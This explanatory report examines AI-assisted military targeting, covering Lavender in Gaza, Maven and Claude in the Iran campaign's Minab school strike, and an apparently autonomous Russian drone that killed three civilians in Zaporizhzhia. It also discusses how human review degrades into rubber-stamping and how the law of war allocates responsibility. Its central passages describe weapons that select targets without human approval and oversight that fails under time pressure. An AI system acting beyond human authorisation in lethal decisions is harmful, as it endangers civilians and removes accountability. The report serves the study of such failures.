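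The experiments also showed participants every object. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) argues that the greater danger comes earlier, when software removes an alternative before anyone sees it. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes an exercise in which an AI monitored hotel cameras for a particular man. He left by a side door with his head down and in a simple disguise, and the software moved that camera's feed down the list. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that he had left. More time to review the AI's top matches would not have helped, because he wasn't among them.

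### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

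The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing that it might be a threat and deciding to fire. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. It pointed to stress and to the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected. It also faulted Iran for letting an airliner fly close to a battle.

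During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets that their system had misclassified as missiles. In March, a battery killed both crew members of a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, so they believed they had very little time to wait for better evidence.

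The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss blamed several factors, including Patriot's broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, its crew's training and a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment. Horowitz and Kahn write that in both shootdowns an error in an automated aid began a series of human and machine failures, which an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings made worse. According to Talbert, the crews trusted the system's classifications even when human observations contradicted them.

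Neither always trusting the system nor always distrusting it would have saved both aircraft, because the system was right about the airliner and wrong about the Tornado. To know whether to trust it, the crews needed some independent evidence and the time to consult it. The *Vincennes* crew had that evidence on the ship's own displays, which suggests that a few minutes may not be enough for people who are already convinced that they are under attack.

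### The bottleneck argument

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, think that fast, AI-driven warfare will make such failures routine. They argue that a good human decision-maker in a bad position can make the whole system worse. This challenges the usual case for teaming, which is also the official American view, that people and machines together outperform either alone.

Sensors and drones multiply, so more decisions arrive, each of them complicated and tied to others. People can't slow the clock, so a queue forms. Each late decision makes the next one staler, because the battlefield has moved on. An overloaded officer could ask for help, but everyone else is overloaded too, and giving up goes against military culture. Hill and Gerras therefore expect officers to improvise in three ways:

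- **Bundling:** An officer approves a package of recommendations as if it were one decision, and no longer knows what each part contains. The machine effectively makes the smaller choices.
- **Deference:** The officer accepts recommendations without following the procedure for checking them. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender who called himself a "stamp of approval".
- **Changing the settings:** Without permission, the officer lowers the priority of some decisions, extends their deadlines, hides detail or lets the software handle more cases by itself.

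The third response could be the most dangerous, because it changes the system for other people who don't know it has changed. If one cell extends its deadlines, an artillery unit further along may fire on a position that the enemy has left. Improvisation also conceals the overload. Hill and Gerras compare it to an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two workers can't wrap chocolates as fast as the conveyor belt delivers them, so they eat some and hide others in their clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through and orders the belt sped up.

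The reasoning is persuasive as a warning, but it is stated more confidently than the evidence justifies. The two professors rely mainly on reports about Lavender, and Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that its operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Experiments partly support the prediction that hurried people defer to the machine. Pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried, but the cadets' main failing was to ignore good advice. None of the experiments let people bundle decisions or change the software's settings, so the other two predictions remain untested.

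### Can training, design or a lighter workload fix it?

One reply to Hill and Gerras is that armies can prevent this through training and system design. The cadets are the best evidence for training, because they followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. But they also identified more of the aircraft in practice (77%, against 52%) and took the test three years later, when people had more experience of AI. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but it may partly reflect who applies to the army and whom the army accepts. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier results are a reason for caution about short courses, since people with a little knowledge of AI changed their answers most readily. The cadets' education also didn't make them any better at accepting correct advice.

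Better interfaces could help people spot a machine's errors, but some plausible improvements, such as having it explain its reasoning, can backfire. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations (2026)*, explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate overall. Talbert suggests hiding the machine's confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, making it as easy to question a target as to approve it, and requiring a one-sentence reason for each strike. If typing that sentence takes 15 of a reviewer's 43 seconds, 28 are left to look at the target. Talbert admits that his measures take time and that people under pressure will find ways around them.

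People also make many mistakes without a machine's advice. The cadets misidentified nearly a quarter of the aircraft during practice, when they had no time limit or adviser. The pathologists were less accurate on their own than with a flawed AI. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, fewer than half of the options people drew up unaided were valid. None of these experiments meets every requirement of a fair test. Such a test would compare a person-machine team with the person alone and the machine alone, under the same time limit, and count wrong strikes separately from missed ones.

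The most direct way to ease the bottleneck is to give people fewer decisions. In a second experiment with the radar screen, Kaza and colleagues had the software refer only the contacts for which a human judgement would most reduce the expected loss from errors, and decide the rest itself. The 14 volunteers who produced usable data made fewer serious errors this way than when the software chose referrals without using information about the contacts. However, they saw only 70 to 100 of the 360 contacts. That may be acceptable for sorting radar contacts, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants a person to judge every strike.

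The other way to reduce the reviewers' workload is to send them fewer nominations. Hill and Gerras say little about this option, perhaps because they have high-intensity war in mind, where the enemy largely sets the pace. A crew can't choose how many incoming missiles it faces, but a headquarters planning strikes on buildings usually has more control over how many targets it reviews. If its ten reviewers need seven minutes for each target, they can handle about 1,000 in a shift. A commander who sends them 10,000 is choosing to allow only 43 seconds for each.

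## What happened when AI targeting was used in recent wars?

In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly gave its reviewers even less time than that. Most of what outsiders know about its methods comes from unnamed intelligence officers who spoke in 2023 and 2024 to +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and Local Call, its Hebrew partner. The military disputes their account and has not released records that would settle the matter.

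### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The officers described the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures to bomb, and Lavender, which proposes people. *AI in the War Room*, from the Israeli trade site iHLS, likewise reports that both systems have analysed surveillance data and generated strike lists. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and the officers said it marked up to 37,000 of them as suspects.

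In their account, the most important approval came early in the war and covered the whole list. Staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. Commanders then let officers act on the other names without examining the intelligence behind each one. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters. This check could catch an error only if the software had picked a woman. A man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone would pass.

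The Israeli military says that its software only helps analysts cross-reference information. According to Outlook India (2026), the military says that analysts find the targets, an authorised officer approves each one, and a commander decides whether to strike. It has also denied using AI to identify militants. Kahn and colleagues doubt that reviewers had only seconds.

Both sides agree that a person approved each strike, but they disagree about what that person looked at before approving it. Review by an analyst, an officer and a commander provides three checks only if they look at different evidence. If all three work from the same list, they may repeat its mistakes.

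According to a War on the Rocks (2026) commentary on British military AI, Amnesty International and a UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly through its reported use of Lavender. Israel denies the accusation. Even if the officers' account is accurate, the software can't explain all of those deaths. The officers also said commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. People set that limit, and bystanders would have died under it even if every name on the list had been correct. The military says it weighs the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

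### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. iHLS, citing another outlet, reports that the two countries together carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. The usual figure for the first 24 hours is more than 1,000 targets. The two numbers may not be comparable, since one target can take several strikes.

Another commentary in War on the Rocks gives a figure of about 86 seconds per targeting decision, which is 24 hours divided by 1,000 strikes. This is the average time between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target. Staffs had chosen many of the targets before the war began, and several people could review different targets at once. If 20 reviewers split 1,000 targets over 24 hours, they would have almost 29 minutes for each.

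The tempo was still disputed months later. Ya Libnan's *Iran War Updates* (2026) reports that in November Iran's UN ambassador said US forces had used AI to plan and carry out some 2,000 attacks in four days. That would be 500 a day, about half the first day's rate, so the number is plausible. The claim about AI comes from a government at war with the United States, and Ya Libnan gives no evidence for it.

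There is better evidence that software sped up the preparation. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review of the Iran campaign's worst known mistake. They said that staffs in past conflicts took hours to list proposed targets and check them against the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they said, staffs did much of this in several minutes with Maven, software made by the US company Palantir.

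Maven also ran Claude, a commercial language model whose maker, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the model's military uses. According to the War on the Rocks commentary, Maven and Claude together "helped generate and prioritize targets". That could mean Claude proposed new targets, ranked ones that analysts had already found, or summarised the intelligence about them, which are very different degrees of delegation.

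### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media reported 168 dead. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, though Shalev's newsletter reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

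The Pentagon has not released that inquiry. The most detailed public account comes from officials who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times, and they may have had reasons to blame the software, the staff cuts or the White House instead of their own colleagues. They described a series of missed chances that began years before the war.

**Finding and identifying the target.** The school stands on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and US analysts had recorded the site as military. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to planners' main targeting database, where the site was still classified as military.

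The UN fact-finding mission describes the intelligence somewhat differently. According to The Straits Times' summary, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, US forces relied on inadequately verified information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, since planners who believed the building was military would have more readily believed that a commander was there. A recent photograph would have shown them that the building was a school, but they would have needed a second source to confirm the commander's whereabouts.

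Central Command put the Revolutionary Guard's navy high on its list of targets. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old label, alongside other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The commentary on British military AI says that an algorithm reportedly "identified" the target. But according to the officials, people had identified it years earlier, and the software repeated their mistake and gave the site a high priority.

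Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers traditionally examine a target before commanders approve it. The officials said the White House's demand for an overwhelming first blow left less time to finalise the target list. Some Central Command staff also relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

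Central Command's civilian-harm team might have raised a question about the site, but it never saw it. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. Commanders had also decided to keep the team out of planning. Its reviews, which included mapping the civilians around a target, were routine but not compulsory. The officials could not say whether such a review would have caught the error.

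Who gave the final approval for the Minab strike, what that person saw and how long they had are not public. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, has said he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His view is an informed guess, not a finding of the inquiry.

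**Attacking it.** The missiles appear to have hit where their crews aimed them. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN experts concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the neighbouring base. Once the school had been mistakenly targeted, the missiles' accuracy made it more likely to be hit.

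Within hours of the strike on a girls' elementary school in Iran, some Pentagon personnel knew that the United States was responsible. Within days, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought so too (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Hegseth then announced an inquiry under a general from outside Central Command. Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for months, but on 14 July President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

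In its report, published on 17 September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, because US forces went ahead despite knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Some independent lawyers also doubt the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the war-crimes analysis, while Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

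### Old data, software or review?

The old data is the best-supported cause. If the school had been classified correctly, it would probably not have been on the list. This kind of error can also happen without AI, as when NATO's planners made a similar mistake in Belgrade in 1999.

The review also failed, because several years of satellite images contradicted the label but nobody who could remove the target acted on them. The demand for speed and the staff cuts matter at least as much as the software, since a rushed staff using a spreadsheet might have bombed the same building.

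The case against Maven is weaker and more specific. No public evidence shows that it malfunctioned, and a program can pass on a false record while working as designed. But staff who expected it to catch stale intelligence may have checked less carefully themselves, and this kind of automation bias can arise even when a program makes no mistake. The unpublished report may show how many people expected Maven to catch stale intelligence and whether any of them handled the Minab file.

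The Minab strike is also a poor basis for judging AI-assisted targeting in general. It is known because the victims were children and the wreckage was easy to photograph. Nobody outside the US military can say how many other first-day targets were wrong, or how many mistakes a slower staff would have made with the same list.

The United States has responded by using more software. Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These checks are a reasonable fix for the 2019 failure, since a program can easily compare notes across separate databases, which is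 tedious for people. They also make the staff's mistaken belief partly true, which may encourage staff to rely on the system to catch errors that it still can't detect.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone strike

The disputes over Gaza and Iran concern people who approved a machine's proposals. On 6 July 2026, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, a small Russian drone apparently selected its target without human approval. It dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svyrin and Roman Karpii.

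The New York Times reported in August that operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, and that software on board then picked the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* relays the evidence in some detail:

- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage of Russian drones. These are small computers, sold for a few hundred dollars, that can run image-recognition software. Nvidia confirmed from a photograph that the device was its product. It says that it doesn't sell them in Russia, though resellers do.
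- The drones had no antennas for remote control.
- Ukrainian specialists could read the data on an unencrypted module. It held pictures of terrain and code that, they say, showed which objects the system had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

The missing antennas are weak evidence on their own, because a drone can also fly a fixed route to fixed coordinates without a pilot. The code is the strongest evidence, since a drone that only follows a route doesn't need to recognise a propane tank. Some of this material came from other drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, so part of the case for autonomous targeting on 6 July depends on the drones being similar. All the investigators were Ukrainian, and Russia has not confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting.

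Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, from the Greek news site Newsbeast, reports that she has also cautioned that the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. The drone would still count as an autonomous weapon system, because it chose the object to attack after launch. But people made the choice that most endangered civilians when they sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

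It is therefore hard to say how much the autonomy added to the harm. A pilot watching a live picture might have steered around the wall, or seen people and turned away, but might equally have hit the propane tanks and caused a larger explosion.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. Defenders often place jammers near the target to drown out these signals with noise. Jamming can also block the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position.

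Armies on both sides first responded to jamming with software that guides the drone over the last stretch of its flight. The pilot still picks the target on the screen, but if the picture then disappears, the drone keeps tracking the target and steers into it. This works only if the radio link lasts until the target comes into view. When jamming covers a wider area, the pilot has to give up the attack or let the software find a target.

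Ukraine's defence ministry says that an operator of the country's newest interceptor drones selects an incoming Shahed attack drone and gives the order to engage, after which the interceptor can guide itself and attack. Russia appears to have started letting drones choose their own targets. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си при удар* reports that, according to Ukrainian authorities, Russia has tested autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. It adds that both countries are developing drones that can choose targets without direct human involvement.

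Outlook India points out that resistance to jamming does not make a weapon autonomous. A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing camera images with a map and still wait for a person to approve the target, but the approval requires a connection to the operator. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't interrupt, though the cable limits range and can snag or break. For long flights over heavily jammed ground, the simplest solution is to let the drone attack without human approval. A drone without an antenna has no control link for the enemy to jam, but its operators can't call off the attack.

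### Would more time have helped?

| | Gaza, on the officers' account | Minab | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a person decided | An officer approved each name | Probably at final approval, and earlier when staff reviewed the list | Before launch, when operators picked the petrol station |
| Time for that decision | About 20 seconds | Not public | Not public, and none once the drone arrived |
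| What went wrong | About one name in ten was wrong | The site's classification was years out of date | The drone hit a nearby building and killed three civilians |
| Would more time have exposed it? | Only with access to the intelligence behind the name | Probably, with a recent image | Probably not |

Extra minutes would have been most useful at Minab, where the strike could have waited because the building wasn't going to move. An imagery specialist could have opened a recent picture of the site and seen the football pitch and the dividing wall. But the US military had already had almost a decade to notice them, and one analyst did. More time would have helped only if someone had been responsible for looking and able to take the target off the list.

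To check a name that Lavender produced in Gaza, an officer needed the phone records or surveillance reports that had led the system to it, and perhaps an hour to read them. Spending longer on the name and score alone would have achieved little. Doing the fuller check for thousands of names would have required far more staff or far fewer strikes. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned more generally that human approval of AI-enabled decisions may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

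More time for review would not have helped at Zaporizhzhia. The operators could not have known before launch who would be standing near the petrol station when the drone arrived, and they could not change its course after launch.

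## What does the law of war require a person to decide?

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the written rules on attacks, does not explicitly require a human to decide to fire. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in 1977 was understood to mean people. Some lawyers now hold that the law requires human judgement, because only people and states can owe legal duties. Others hold that it requires attacks to be lawful but lets armed forces choose their tools.

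The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. Most lawyers think its main rules on attacks still bind them as customary law, which develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it.

### Distinction

Article 48 requires the warring sides to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

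Software can supply many of the facts. For a tank or an incoming missile, recognising the object nearly settles whether it is a legitimate target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role under the Geneva Conventions, calls such things military objectives "by nature". Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change within the hour. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for UN talks on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. People are even harder to classify, because a camera may show a man with a rifle but not whether he is fighting, guarding his shop or about to surrender.

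The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school or a house has no military use. It doesn't define how much doubt triggers these rules. If a program rates someone 90% likely to be a militant, somebody has to decide whether the remaining 10% counts as doubt under the law. A machine can apply a threshold, but whoever chooses it is deciding how many civilians to put at risk.

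### Proportionality

Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander has to estimate the harm and the advantage, then compare them.

Software is most useful for estimating the civilian harm. It can model a blast and calculate how many people are likely to be in a building at 3 am. The military advantage depends on the commander's plan. For example, destroying a radar that covers tonight's flight route is worth more today than next week. Harm and advantage have no common unit of measurement, and experienced commanders disagree about how to weigh them. A program trained on their past decisions could imitate their judgments, but it would also copy their mistakes, and there would be no agreed set of correct answers to test it against.

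A headquarters can reduce the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage to a fixed number of permitted civilian deaths, as Israeli commanders reportedly did for strikes on junior militants. A program could then apply that number to thousands of cases. Article 57 calls for a judgement about each attack, but the people who set the number would be judging before they knew the place, time or target of any particular strike.

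### Precautions in attack

Article 57 requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. A machine can help with much of this by suggesting a smaller bomb, searching other databases for a note that contradicts the target's label, or raising an alarm when a crowd gathers. Deciding when to stop checking is a judgement, because it means weighing the chance of a mistake against the risks of waiting.

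The duty to cancel is hard to apply to a weapon without a radio link, such as the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Artillery crews can't call back a shell either, and nobody considers shells unlawful for that reason. But a shell lands soon after firing, at a place its crew chose. If a drone spends an hour looking for a target, its operators have to decide before launch how to deal with anything that might change in that hour.

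### Weapons review

Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers make that judgement using engineers' test results. A machine can produce much of the evidence, for example by running thousands of simulated attacks. It cannot determine what error rate makes a weapon unlawful, because the treaty sets no limit and the answer depends on where and against what the force intends to use the weapon.

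A review covers the software as it was when tested, but suppliers retrain and replace their models. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, Australia should specify when such a change requires a new review. To show how quickly a supplier can change, the article cites the US government's termination of Anthropic's federal contract in February 2026, which the company then challenged in court.

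Scholars also disagree about whether Article 36 applies to decision-support systems. A program that ranks targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, though it may be part of a method of warfare. If the article does not apply, a state could deploy a system like Lavender without a legal review of the software.

### A strike recommendation with ninety seconds to decide

The Cove describes a situation an Australian commander might face. At 2.47 am a partner country's system recommends a strike on one of seven targets on a list. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, have spent sixteen hours recording the target's pattern of life. The system reports a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice.

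The legal officer advises, and the commander decides and answers for the decision. Between them they need to establish the following:

| What they must establish | What the force could do beforehand | What is left for the ninety seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a lawful one | Have its own analyst check the partner's sources | Does the latest picture still match? |
| The expected civilian harm is not excessive | Estimate the harm for each suitable weapon, and record why the target matters | Has anyone arrived since? |
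| The recommendation is reliable | Test the system and learn what 0.94 means | Is there a warning about this model or its data? |
| The commander has authority | Compare the partner's rules with Australia's rules of engagement | Does this strike fall within them? |
| Someone can stop the attack | Agree who may call it off, and how | Is the channel open? |

The Cove proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer, including whether the target looks lawful based on evidence independent of the AI. That leaves six seconds per question, enough to confirm an answer but not to work one out. It also suggests requiring a second officer's approval for risky strikes and flagging recommendations from AI systems whose training data is unknown or comes from a partner.

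A commander could read too much into the confidence score. Suppose all seven targets on the list have the same score, and testing has shown that the system is right 94% of the time when it gives that score. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the seven is wrong is 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35%. The score also does not account for bystanders.

Most of the work should therefore be done during the sixteen hours. If the partner's staff could watch the target for that long, an Australian analyst and a lawyer could have joined them. The commander would then have used the ninety seconds to check for changes, which is manageable.

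Additional Protocol I does not define "feasible". In separate protocols on mines and incendiary weapons, states defined feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Courts likewise judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

When taking precautions, a commander only has to do what is feasible, which may not include sending a second drone to look if a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town. This standard also allows for an honest mistake that a careful officer could have made on the same evidence. It does not excuse skipping a ten-second check or neglecting preparation that the force had months to do. The bans on attacking civilians and on causing excessive harm have no exception for lack of time, so a commander who still has real doubts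 after ninety seconds must not attack.

The reason for the deadline also matters, and The Cove's scenario doesn't give one. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish time shortages caused by the threat, such as a missile in flight, from those commanders create by expecting people to keep pace with software. They cite an Israeli source who complained that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. It seems hard for a force to call a check infeasible when its own quota left no time for it, but courts have yet to test that reading of the word on targeting software.

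### Who is responsible for a wrong strike?

Suppose the commander approves and the strike kills a family. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and under Article 91 of the protocol it may have to pay compensation. A claimant against the state doesn't generally have to prove what any particular officer was thinking. Convicting an individual is much harder, because a prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind.

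The protocol treats wilful attacks on civilians as grave breaches. International judges have read "wilful" to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but not simple carelessness. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar for conviction, generally requiring that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. If an officer believed the system's recommendation, the officer intended to hit a militant. That belief is easy to claim and hard to disprove, since a log may show that the officer had the file open for 20 seconds but not what the officer was thinking.

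Prosecutors can also rely on command responsibility. Under Articles 86 and 87, commanders must prevent and repress breaches by their subordinates. They are liable if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was about to commit a breach, and they failed to take feasible steps to stop it. The International Criminal Court applies a similar test to military commanders, so a prosecutor may not need to prove that the commander had intent. But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Software cannot commit a crime, and if the officer who trusted it had no criminal intent, there may be no crime for which the commander can be held liable.

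Negligence is hard to prove for a different reason. A court has to compare what the commander did with what a reasonable commander would have done, and according to The Cove, published Australian doctrine has not yet set that standard for AI recommendations. Many people may also have contributed to the mistake, each in a way that may look too small to punish. At Minab, they included the analysts who left an old label in place and the officials who cut the civilian-harm team. Amoroso and colleagues also point out that an officer who wrongly overrules the software will take the blame personally, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the software.

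Amoroso and colleagues try to avoid the problem of intent by looking at a whole list of targets. They argue that if about 10% of Lavender's names were wrong, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people who were not lawful targets, which they consider a breach of distinction and proportionality, and possibly a war crime. The arithmetic supports their claim of virtual certainty. If each of 100 names has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A commander who approves the list can therefore be practically sure that it contains mistakes, even though an officer who approves one name takes a 10% risk.

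The further claim that this is a war crime is weaker. Any commander who orders a thousand strikes on the basis of human intelligence also knows that some will go wrong, and that knowledge doesn't legally amount to an intention to attack civilians. The argument is stronger as a claim that commanders failed to take precautions. If the Israeli officers' disputed account is right, commanders knew the error rate, could have ordered fuller checks and chose not to. That would breach Article 57, but failure to take precautions is not, by itself, on the International Criminal Court's list of war crimes.

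### Is existing law enough?

Many states want new rules partly because of this difficulty. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that they see gaps in accountability because humanitarian law binds states and individuals, not machines. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, argues that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful human control over it.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. It finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. The restriction on other weapons would have barred Russia from sending an autonomous drone to choose a target at a Zaporizhzhia petrol station, which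 is at most a military objective because of its use, purpose or location.

The United States and Russia reply that existing law suffices. It already forbids commanders to use a weapon, whatever its software, if they cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. At a September meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. It claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

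Part of the dispute is about when people must exercise judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that one question before delegates was whether people can do so indirectly, before a system selects its target. Türkiye thinks they can. In a United Nations transcript, it says that the law does not require constant, direct human control in every phase, and that a weapon may act on its own within mission parameters that a person has authorised.

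The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance. The ICRC calls its proposed limits additional to existing law, and so concedes that the current treaties don't contain them. Its proposal would also allow automatic defences against missiles, which are military objectives by nature.

The argument that general rules give soldiers too little guidance seems a stronger case for new ones. Allies who accept much the same law describe the human role differently. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while a British defence publication requires "appropriate human oversight". In The Cove's scenario, the commander spends part of the ninety seconds asking the legal officer whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies. A treaty could settle that question, but only for the states that joined it.

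### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that limits arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. They described the human role as "control and human judgment". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said this was required to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict.

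The group's December 2025 draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the new word order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". A United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise control.

The draft on the table that week also said what control involves. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four components:

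- a responsible chain of command that can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The adopted version still specifies how people exercise control, according to In den Bosch, but it is weaker elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for late changes. States removed references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The reference to predictability matters for precautions because a commander cannot limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee. In den Bosch says the text still requires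 that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

These elements are not legally binding. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), France reminded delegates that the text is not a treaty, and Türkiye stated for the record that the words "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard. Still, 76 states had by then called for negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority of its membership.

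Support was much wider in New York, where 163 states voted on 29 October for a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations. The vote took place in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

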